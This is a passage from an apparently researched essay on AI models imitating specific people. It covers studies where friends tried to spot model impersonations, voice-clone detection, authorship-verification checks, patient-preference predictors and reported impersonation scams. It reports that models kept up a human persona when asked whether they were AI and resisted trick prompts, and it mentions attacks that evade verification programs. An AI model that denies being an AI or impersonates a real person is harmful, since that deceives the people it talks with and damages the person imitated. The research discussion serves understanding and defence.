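Language models can already pass for human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. But the model was playing an invented character, so it didn't have to resemble a specific person.

Imitating a public figure in front of strangers also seems easy. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, collected 520 answers that 112 panellists had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They had GPT-4 Turbo imitate each panellist answering the same questions, using only the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and what it had learned in training. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that a model had written some of them.

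The participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. The difference was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong speaker, so they didn't simply accept every answer as authentic.

The real panellists were speaking live on television, which probably made their answers read worse when written down. Still, the imitations were very different in style. They hardly ever used phrases like "I think", which the panellists used often, and their vocabulary was more varied. Participants either didn't notice these differences or didn't count them against the imitations.

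### Friends and relatives

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested imitations of 12 people on 114 of their acquaintances, from casual contacts to close family. Participants had three-minute text chats, each with either the person they knew or a model, and after each chat rated on a seven-point scale whether they had been talking to a human or an AI. The researchers supplied the topics, some of which required personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, and some of which did not, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The models replied at about the imitated person's typing speed.

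The researchers gave three commercial models 15 to 38 messages that the person had written in a chat. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a much smaller open model with 8 billion weights, by training an adapter on the person's message history. Most versions also had a memory. A language model built it by summarising old conversations as individual experiences, then grouping these into broader themes. During a chat, another model searched the themes and retrieved up to seven relevant memories.

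| Who was chatting | Accepted as the real person | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with sample messages and memory | 5.4% | 2.2 |
| o1, with sample messages and memory | 12.5% | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with sample messages and memory | 25.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama, 500 training examples and memory | 25.4% | 4.5 |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples and memory | 35.1% | 4.5 |
| Llama, full history without memory | 42.1% | 4.6 |
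| Llama, full history and memory | 44.4% | 4.8 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 2.7 |

In the last row, acquaintances took the real person for an AI almost three times in ten, so the best model's result should be compared with 71% rather than 100%. A judge who met the real person and the best model equally often would be right about 63% of the time, which gives the model an indiscernibility of 0.74. For GPT-4o, the judge would be right 83% of the time and the indiscernibility would be 0.35.

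Shi and colleagues emphasise how little data the method needs, and say that 500 examples can be enough to beat the best prompted model. In the table, the two perform about equally, with a difference far smaller than the error. Still, a small model matching Claude after so little training is a striking result.

The benefit of memory is also uncertain. Memory raised the acceptance rate by only 2.3 points. Ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.17 for chats on personal topics and fell from 3.48 to 3.19 for chats on general ones, where the model sometimes inserted a remembered detail that didn't fit. None of these changes is large compared with its error.

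### What gave the models away

The prompted models were too enthusiastic and too polished, even when they used the person's own abbreviations and emojis. *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts* (Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi, 2024) had earlier found much the same. It used nine years of messages between two friends, one of whom rated the models' output from 0 to 6. GPT-4 Turbo, with recent messages in its prompt, scored 5.3 for coherence but only 1.8 for sounding like the pair. A small model fine-tuned on the messages scored 3.9 for coherence and 4.4 for sounding like them.

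The fine-tuned models in *IMPersona* had the right tone but tended to change the subject suddenly. People do this in real message histories too, usually because something has happened outside the chat, so a model that learns to change the subject without learning why will seem erratic.

Asking about the present was the most reliable way to identify a model. Participants who asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the person was and what it was like there, consistently identified the AI. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. Well-known trick prompts meant to make a chatbot drop its role were not much better.

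Participants did best if they texted the target often or had more experience with AI. Friends and even siblings did poorly if they rarely texted the target, presumably because they knew the target's voice and face much better than the target's writing. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, so Shi and colleagues expect a broader group would be easier to fool.

### The same replies, judged by strangers and friends

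*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both strangers and friends as judges, unlike *IMPersona*, which had no strangers. The researchers built several models of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages, then had the volunteer and the models answer 60 questions, half on everyday topics and half on opinions and preferences. Five strangers, who had read a short profile of the volunteer, and seven friends of at least three years ranked the same replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

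The friends put the real reply first more often than any model's. The strangers instead significantly preferred the replies of a model that searched the volunteer's old messages but had no fine-tuning, a kind of model the friends ranked among the worst. A reply can evidently sound more like a plausible person while sounding less like the volunteer. The study covers only one volunteer, and its judges saw single replies, so they couldn't ask a follow-up question.

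Wellyanto and colleagues included a human impersonator for comparison, which the other studies did not. In ten groups of three friends, one friend acted as judge, chatting with the other two at once to work out which was a named friend and which was pretending to be that friend. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that guessing could easily produce, although their average confidence was about 80%.

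An AI system then imitated one of the researchers, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a short autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations over ten years. Twenty friends who had known him for two to thirteen years took part without knowing that an AI was involved. They chose the system over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real man over the system in 13 of 20. Either result could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system was more convincing than his friends or less convincing than the man himself.

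The rules made the judges' task harder than it would be in ordinary life. Each chat was about an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, and players could be disqualified for asking unrelated personal questions. But the judges knew that one of the two players was an impostor, which people normally have no reason to suspect.

The friends who noticed something wrong mostly said the system had the man's style but overdid it. It used too many emojis, repeated itself, and opened a conversation with one of his favourite phrases, which he usually saved for the end. It also let an insult pass when he would have answered back. One friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been together for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange but didn't refer to the trip.

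### Models that can search the web

All these conversations used models from 2024 or earlier that could not search the web during a chat. A 2026 model with a search tool could look up the Super Bowl halftime show, so questions about the news are probably no longer a reliable test. A search would help less with questions about where Anna is sitting or what she told a friend yesterday.

A model with access to her messages could answer some of those questions too. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. An operator who is Anna, or who has access to her account, therefore has an easier task than an outsider who has only her public posts.

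Search wouldn't fix an overdone style or a reluctance to disagree. Newer models may have improved on both, but none of these studies tested whether a 2026 model could fool the target's friends. The 44% in *IMPersona* came from a small 2024 model, so it shouldn't be taken as an upper limit.

### What a copied voice adds

People also recognise each other by voice, and software can now copy a voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers and played the clones to listeners who didn't know the speakers. Listeners judged a real recording and a clone of the same speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the typical listener thought they were the same person only 11% of the time. When asked whether a clone was real or artificial,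 listeners were right 61% of the time.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people who know the speaker may be harder to fool, because they remember a friend's or partner's voice in much more detail. The evidence is mixed. Participants in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) recognised a familiar person's cloned voice but often remarked on how it differed from the original. Yet *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners who knew the speaker, a professor, correctly recognised the clone only 37% of the time.

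A cloned voice does not improve a model's judgement. Barrington and colleagues used voice clones to read transcripts of what the real speakers had said, so their study did not test whether a model could decide what to say. In an actual impersonation, a person or a language model has to supply the words. The cloned voice may make a listener less likely to question them.

### Programs that check identity by behaviour

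A behavioural check compares new behaviour with a record of the person's past behaviour and accepts it if the two are similar enough. For writing, a program typically turns each text into a vector and measures the distance between the vectors, much as the chess embedding does with games. Whoever runs the check must choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off rejects more impostors but also rejects the real person more often, because nobody writes exactly the same way every time.

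In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six recent models against such a program. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a consistent style, showed each model three of a reviewer's texts, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. The average distance between two reviews was 0.197 when the same person wrote both and 0.371 when different people did. A cut-off of 0.265 best separated the two cases.

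| Model | Average distance from the reviewer's own texts | Accepted as the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | above 0.43 | 0% |

By this measure, every model except Gemini wrote less like the reviewer than a typical other reviewer did. Gemini succeeded largely by copying. With each of the two prompts the researchers tried, it copied around 700 sentences exactly from the texts it had been shown. When the researchers compared two sets of reviews by the same person, they found only 58 shared sentences across all 100 reviewers. One imitation repeated a reviewer's complaint about a purchase almost word for word, changing little except the brand. The program accepted many of these texts, but a reader who had the originals would notice the copying.

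The result is similar for more private kinds of writing. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o imitate how particular people write e-mails, text messages and tweets, then tested the results with six methods for verifying who wrote a text. Most methods rejected the imitations with all four kinds of prompt, though one method's scores were close to undecided. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to pick up an ordinary person's style from a few samples.

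Zeng and Nini think part of the reason is that the imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the real authors' texts, since people reuse the same words and phrases. This explanation also makes a rejection ambiguous, because some programs may be reacting to general signs of machine writing and would reject a model of Anna even if it had captured what is distinctive about her. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) makes the same distinction for speech, where detecting an artificial recording is a different task from deciding whom it sounds like.

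These results are for simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite more sophisticated attacks that deceived checking programs up to 78% of the time. The programs' accuracy also varies with the type of text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested whether a style-comparison program could pick an author's real continuation of a text over one by GPT-4o. The program was right every time for transcripts of speech but only 55% of the time for academic writing, where guessing would score 50%.

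Comparing distributions of moves, as Sogliuzzo and colleagues did, could serve as a similar check in chess. Even their closest model differed from its player more than any player differed from himself, so a well-chosen cut-off would have accepted all the real players and rejected all the models.

Programs and experts can also catch impostors who have fooled the target's family. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote e-mails in her name to her relatives and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that he used them differently within sentences than she had.

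### Seeming like someone and deciding like them

Starbuck could rely on shared knowledge that no stranger would have, and he had to make few decisions that his wife's family could check. Passing for someone in a short exchange probably always depends more on manner and shared knowledge than on predicting the person's decisions well, because every message shows manner and decisions are rare. The chats in *IMPersona* averaged only six or seven messages, counting both sides.

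Suppose a friend knows that Anna turns down 80% of invitations to go away for the weekend, and a model of her writes exactly as she does but turns down only 50%. The friend starts out thinking it equally likely that the messages come from Anna or from the model. If the reply to an invitation is yes, the probability that it is really Anna falls to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

If the reply is no, the probability that the friend is dealing with Anna rises to 62%. Neither a yes nor a no is enough to tell, even though the model is badly wrong about this habit. After ten invitations, five of them accepted, the probability is about 10%, and after twenty, with ten accepted, it is about 1%. The friend can detect a poor copy from its decisions, but only after seeing enough of them, as with chess moves. The longest conversations in these studies lasted ten minutes.

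The *Question Time* experiment gives direct evidence that a model can seem authentic while taking a different position from the person it imitates. Participants judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the panellist's real answer. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these pairs and found that the model had taken a different position in 13. They estimate that this happened in about 13% of all the imitations, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 8% to 19%. Similarity of content had hardly any relation to how authentic an imitation seemed, so viewers would have had difficulty noticing when it gave a politician the wrong opinion.

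Friends are better placed to notice an imitation, and sometimes they do. In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, one friend noticed that the system failed to answer an insult as the man it imitated would have, and another thought it less proactive than he was. Close friends could recognise such reactions at once, but few people could say as confidently how a friend would vote on a new proposal or divide a sum of money.

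A model can also predict a person's decisions accurately without sounding like them. Park and colleagues' twins predicted survey answers almost as well from bullet points as from full interviews, and a vector representing a chess player contains no language.

Guo and colleagues found signs of the same split within language models. Fine-tuning on the volunteer's messages helped mainly with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while searching the old messages helped more with questions about opinions. Asked what films the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned model gave a short, natural answer naming mysteries and science fiction. The model with search named action and fantasy in a less personal tone, and a model that combined the two methods chose science fiction. These answers conflict, so at least one model must have represented the volunteer's tastes poorly.

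## What changes for people whose decisions can be copied?

A model can harm the person it imitates even when nobody mistakes it for that person. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues focus mostly on uses that don't deceive anyone about who is acting. An operator can practise on a model of someone before meeting them, use it in their place, or use it to simulate events that never took place. People can also delegate tasks to models of themselves. The paper uses imagined cases rather than experiments, but some of its arguments can be checked against later measurements of how closely models imitate people.

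### Practising on a copy

A rival who rents a model of Anna can play against it as often as time allows, set up any position, and take back moves that don't work. The rival can also have a chess engine play against the model to find weaknesses that no person would think to test. Players have always studied their opponents' past games, but they had to work out for themselves what an opponent would do in a new position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call it an open question whether practising on a model is better than studying the games. If it is better, players who can't get a model of their opponent will be at a disadvantage.

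Even good models of club players fail to predict about four moves in ten, so some of the weaknesses the engine finds will be in the model's play and not in Anna's. The rival could waste weeks preparing for a mistake she doesn't make.

Suppose Anna is hiring, and a candidate practises for the interview on a model of her. The candidate may learn which parts of their experience she cares about, which helps them both. But the candidate can also find out whether she responds better to boasting or modesty, that she follows baseball, and that she has been through a difficult divorce. These details help an unqualified candidate as much as a qualified one.

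McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that this kind of rehearsal can harm Anna even if the candidate never lies to her. Finding out what works on someone is normally risky, because a clumsy remark can't be taken back and people who ask personal questions usually reveal something about themselves. A model removes both risks, because the candidate can restart it after every failure and Anna learns nothing from these attempts. By the time they meet, the candidate may have rehearsed the conversation a hundred times without her knowing. She would probably be more cautious if she knew, so the candidate's advantage depends partly on her ignorance. That is why McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise the issue of consent even for models trained only on public data.

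A candidate who asks one of Anna's friends for advice also gains an advantage, and few people would object to that. A model differs mainly in degree. A friend gives a few general hints, whereas a model lets the candidate run any number of trials and may pick up patterns that her friends have missed.

The size of this advantage depends on what the candidate wants to know. Using Park and colleagues' interviews instead of demographics improved predictions of people's social and political views, which are useful for building rapport, but not predictions of how they would divide real money. A candidate who practised a salary negotiation on a twin built from such interviews would mostly learn what people in general accept.

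Unlimited trials can partly make up for a poor model. Suppose the candidate tries $n$ answers on the model and uses the one it likes best. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's reactions to these answers and Anna's, counting only what is peculiar to her, since a model of interviewers in general could supply the rest. If reactions follow a bell curve, the chosen answer will beat an average one, in Anna's eyes, by

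$$\text{gain} = \rho \, m_n$$

standard deviations, where $m_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ random draws from the curve. The mega-study by Peng and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between people and their twins. It measured differences between people rather than between answers, so it is only a rough guide to $\rho$.

| Answers tried | Gain with a perfect model | Gain with a correlation of 0.2 |
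|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

A hundred tries on the poor model help almost as much as two tries on a perfect one. The advantage is real but small, and it grows slowly with more tries. The candidate will also be disappointed, because the best of 100 answers looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average on the model, and the real gain is only a fifth of that. The argument about rehearsal is therefore sound, but with today's language models the danger is closer to that of a well-informed salesman than to that of someone who has already had the same conversation many times.

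### Doing a person's work

McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a tutoring company that starts using a model of an especially popular tutor on days when the tutor is ill. If parents are just as happy with the model, the company may stop employing the tutor, and then replace its other tutors with the same model. The popular tutor would lose the job because of qualities that no other person could offer, whereas most discussion of automation concerns generic machines that replace people doing generic work.

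Replacing a person with a simulation can help or harm that person, depending on who chooses it and who benefits. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. A simulation can relieve people of dangerous or unpleasant work, as when a broadcaster uses artificial newsreaders to protect journalists from political retribution. It can substitute for someone who wants to delegate a task. It can also displace someone, usually to save the operator money, and the person displaced typically has no control over it.

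A model can displace a person without imitating them closely, because it only has to satisfy customers. A parent can't check whether the real tutor would have explained fractions in the same way. Leading chess players have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a model could offer the public something similar for almost nothing. Yet in Carlson's system for predicting moves, adding a style vector for players rated above 3000 raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Someone who paid to play a model of Magnus Carlsen would mostly get a very strong generic opponent with his name on it, but Carlsen could still lose income.

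How people treat a model that deals with the public also raises questions with no obvious answers. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask what harm a teaching assistant suffers if students abuse a model of them, and whether a model's rudeness should reflect badly on the person it imitates if that person is rude too.

### Staged events and reputations

Bobby Fischer forfeited his title in 1975 by refusing to play Anatoly Karpov. Models of the two could now play that match, and models of Mozart or a living politician could take part in other events that never happened. Historians and fans might enjoy the results and occasionally learn something. But if Karpov's model won, people might think less of Fischer, even though nobody could check the result against a real match. Such a match would be poor evidence about who would have won, because the style vector that Sogliuzzo and colleagues fitted to Fischer's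 games made their model slightly less like him.

A fictional portrayal can shape what people believe about a real person, even when they know it is fiction. Mark Felt was the secret source in the Watergate scandal, and some of his obituaries credited him with the line "Follow the money". McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that only the character based on him said it, in the film *All the President's Men*.

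They argue that this risk can increase as models improve. Observers will blame a crude model of Anna if it insults someone, but if a model has been right about her many times, they will take its insult as something she would say.

But a better model also makes fewer errors, so the total harm need not keep rising. In this invented example, each model produces 100 statements:

| Model | Errors | Share of errors that observers blame on Anna | Errors blamed on Anna |
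|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Good | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Nearly perfect | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |

Under these assumptions, the good model does the most harm. The numbers could be different, but the harm from errors must eventually fall as models become more accurate, because a perfect model makes no errors. A perfect model could still embarrass Anna by revealing what she would have said.

In Herbold and colleagues' *Question Time* experiment, an imitation could seem authentic even when it took the wrong position. Models can therefore harm the target before their judgement is accurate. This is worse for the target than the original argument implies, since that argument is based on the assumption that observers trust a model because they have seen it get things right.

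Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that if many separate models of people from one group make the same mistake, observers may mistake it for a trait of the group. A fault in a single shared model would be easier to recognise.

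### Acting through a copy of oneself

Consent is less of a problem when people build models of themselves. A model of Anna could answer far more e-mail than she has time for. A chess coach could let thousands of students play against a model of the coach at a discount and charge more for lessons in person. Someone new to a dating site could use a model of themselves to pick out people who seem worth meeting.

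Recipients may value these exchanges less, because a thank-you note written by a model doesn't show that the sender took the trouble to write it, however well it matches the sender's style. If Anna labels such messages, recipients will know how much effort she made, but if nobody does, they may start to doubt the messages she wrote herself. She could also set the model to be more polite than she is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether that is more deceptive than taking a friend's advice on how to sound polite, but they leave the question open.

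How accurate the model must be depends on whether Anna reads the messages before they go out. If she does, even a mediocre model saves her typing, and she can correct its mistakes. If the model sends them itself, its decisions become hers in practice. If it handles 40 invitations a month and answers three quarters of them as she would, she will have to explain ten acceptances or refusals she wouldn't have made, and her reputation, and possibly her legal liability, will depend on them. A model also repeats its owner's faults on a larger scale, so someone who makes offensive remarks on dates could make them to hundreds of people at once.

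### A copy that decides for a patient

The most developed proposal for a model that makes someone's decisions comes from medicine. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives find this distressing and are often wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%.

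In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use public surveys about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate predictor would not respect the patient as an individual, because it would rely on other people's preferences rather than the patient's own reasons.

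In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's e-mails, blog posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment, ideally with permission given in advance. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly they would want it, and how much say they would give their family.

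Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. A population model might predict that she would refuse artificial feeding because most women like her would. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might predict from her own writing that she would accept it. Earp and colleagues argued that a P4 would only have to be somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful, and they described relatives as hardly better than chance. That description seems too harsh if 68% is a typical upper figure for relatives' accuracy, since chance on a yes-or-no question is 50%.

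The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal. Several critics doubted that language models were accurate enough, since their answers can change with the wording of a prompt. Others pointed out that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who can't be asked. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that relatives' predictions can't be checked in such cases either. They suggest asking healthy people what they would want in detailed scenarios, then comparing their answers with predictions from relatives and from a P4. This is a fair test of the two methods, but it can't show whether healthy people know what they would want when ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

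Earp and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' twins as evidence that the P4 is feasible, and write that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than that of most human surrogates. But the 85% is a normalised accuracy, so it can't be compared with the relatives' 68%. The raw accuracy of the interview-based twins was 69% in the latest version of Park and colleagues' study, and the survey questions were not about medical treatment.

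Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents the objection about autonomy as a dilemma. If S's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should read it for themselves, because fine-tuning discards the date of a remark, whom she was talking to and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will rely on what it has learned about people in general. It will then be no better than a population model, and more misleading because it may answer in S's own style.

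Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find the relevant passages in a patient's records, quote them word for word with their date and source, and sort them by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The family and the doctors would then weigh the passages together.

The dilemma leaves out evidence that is too scattered to quote. A hundred games are usually enough to identify a chess player, though no single move is, and a person's attitude to risk or dependence could likewise show in thousands of small choices. It is unclear whether a language model can use such evidence, since hundreds of earlier answers hardly improved the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' twins on new topics. On the measurements so far, Marchegiani's tool looks better, at least for patients who never wrote about anything close to the decision.

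Earp and colleagues also face a difficulty over what the P4 should predict. They give the example of a patient whose fear of needles would have led them to refuse a drip, and think the P4 should ignore the fear and recommend the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. This is a reasonable aim for medicine, but it means that the P4 is not strictly a mimetic model. A mimetic model is supposed to reproduce a person's mistakes, such as Anna's blunders in chess. Testing the P4 against the choices people actually make would therefore count some of its intended corrections as errors, and somebody would have to decide which of a patient's preferences were authentic.

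In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that families and doctors would feel morally or even legally bound to follow a very accurate P4, and could no longer choose what they thought was best for the patient. Earp and colleagues answer that families should be free not to use it, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. But families may still find it hard to overrule a prediction presented as the patient's own wish.

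*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) comes closest to testing the idea. Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train conventional statistical models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographics, one used information likely to be in health records, and one added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

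Earp and colleagues treat this as encouraging for the P4. But even the model that used only demographics predicted better than spouses, so a computer can do that without knowing the individual. The study also covers only one decision and didn't use a language model trained on anyone's writing. At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, a researcher named Ahmad hopes to build models that are right about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, the project is at an early stage, and Ahmad can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to be asked.

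Some of this work now aims to help people while they can still make their own decisions. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive, a document recording someone's wishes about future treatment, which the person would then correct and approve. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns from a person's answers to scenarios and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. An early prototype's suggestions matched participants' choices 86.7% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most popular choices would have matched too.

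This approach avoids the worst problem with the original proposal, because the person can point out the model's mistakes, but it can't help patients like S who never used it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) studied how people might want an AI agent to represent them in planning their care. It concludes that designers will have to keep users' expectations realistic and settle who is accountable for the agent and when it should be switched off.

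### What impostors and companies have imitated

The impersonations officials have reported are much simpler than any of these uses. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. They tried to build rapport, then sent a link that gave them access to the recipient's accounts. They could then use those accounts to approach the recipient's contacts. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), issued in December, traced similar activity back to 2023 and listed members of Congress among those impersonated. Some recipients were officials' relatives and friends.

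The impostors asked for documents and wire transfers, but they also discussed current events, asked about US policy, and offered meetings with senior figures, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* reports that many messages mentioned issues the recipient worked on.

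The FBI's May warning clearly describes only one quality that a model could copy, the voice. The texts used officials' names, but the warning doesn't suggest that anyone had modelled an official's prose, and it doesn't mention faked video calls. An impostor discussing policy has to sound like a plausible official, which a population model can do, but doesn't have to make the decisions a particular official would. The recipients were also rarely able to check, since the impostors tried to move them to an encrypted messaging app after a brief exchange.

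The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) gave similar warnings in June, advising people to watch for unnatural movement in video and flat or choppy speech.

A Ferrari executive stopped one such attack in 2024 by testing shared knowledge, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. The cloned voice was convincing enough to start the conversation, but the caller lacked the real person's memories and couldn't answer a question about a book.

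The writing software Grammarly offered something closer to imitated judgement. Its "expert review" feature, launched in August 2025, gave paying users feedback on their writing "inspired" by named people. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that these people included Stephen King, Steven Pinker and some little-known academics, and that none of them appears to have given permission. The feature offered an opinion on how to improve a text under the name of someone whose opinion readers might value, without copying that person's face or voice.

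The feature probably didn't capture much of anyone's judgement. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit*, the company said it used publicly available information from other companies' language models to make suggestions inspired by the experts' published work. That doesn't describe a model trained on how each person edits. A disclaimer said the experts had no affiliation with Grammarly. On 11 March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued, and the company withdrew the feature the same day, saying it wanted to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented".

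This case supports the concern that an imitation can damage someone's reputation even when it is inaccurate. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Angwin's account of why she sued, which begins with an awkward sentence that Grammarly had written. Bad advice under an editor's or author's name harms them if readers believe it, and here the name made the advice credible before the tool had got anything right. The case also involves displacement, since the company charged for a service that used these people's names and did not pay them.

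None of these cases is a fraud that depended on imitating how a particular person makes decisions. Criminals have had little reason to attempt one, because a cloned voice and an urgent request can work within minutes, before the victim has seen enough decisions to become suspicious. Imitating someone's judgement accurately would matter more in a deception that lasted for months, such as the prolonged phishing attack that McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine, in which a scammer poses as a trusted contact.

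Practising on a model of someone would be much harder to detect than impersonating them. A swindler who had practised this way could use their real name when calling the victim, who would remember only an unusually persuasive stranger. The lack of reported cases is therefore reasonable evidence that fraud using imitations of people's decisions is still rare, but we can infer very little from it about how often people practise on models of those they hope to persuade.

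## What protects a person from being copied without consent?

If Anna found out that a rival had spent months practising against a model of her, she would have few legal grounds to complain. Most laws against imitation protect a person's name, face or voice, or a particular text they wrote, and very few cover how someone makes decisions.

Most of these laws also apply only when the imitation reaches someone other than its operator. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) calls an impersonation "contained" if only the operator sees it, and "uncontained" if the target or other people do. If a rival practises in private against a model of Anna, the impersonation is contained.

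### Names, faces and voices in the United States

In the United States, a right of publicity, which varies by state, lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's statute covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and New York's has a similar list. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also covers software whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. None of these lists includes a person's habits or decisions.

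Courts have sometimes protected people more broadly than the statutes do. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like the one on her show. The advertisement didn't use her name or face. But her claim depended on viewers knowing at once whom the robot represented. If a model only chooses chess moves, users can't tell whom it imitates unless the seller tells them.

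The NO FAKES Act would create a national right, but it is still a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

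Even if it became law, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) wouldn't cover imitations of a person's decisions alone. It limits a digital replica to a highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". The bill also covers products designed or marketed to make replicas of a specific person. A company could still sell a text-only model of a politician, because text is neither a voice nor a visual likeness, but it would need permission to add a realistic clone of the politician's voice.

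The bill still shows what a stronger right might include. A living person could license their likeness but not sell the right to it. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. A company that offered an unauthorised product would owe at least $25,000 in most cases, and could not defend itself by having labelled the product unauthorised or artificial. The right would last ten years after the person's death, and heirs who kept using it could renew it, up to a total of 70 years.

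The NO FAKES Act would make exceptions for news, biography, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also lists an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The bill would override only some newer state laws on voice and visual likeness, so states could presumably still create a right over behaviour.

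### Denmark's bill

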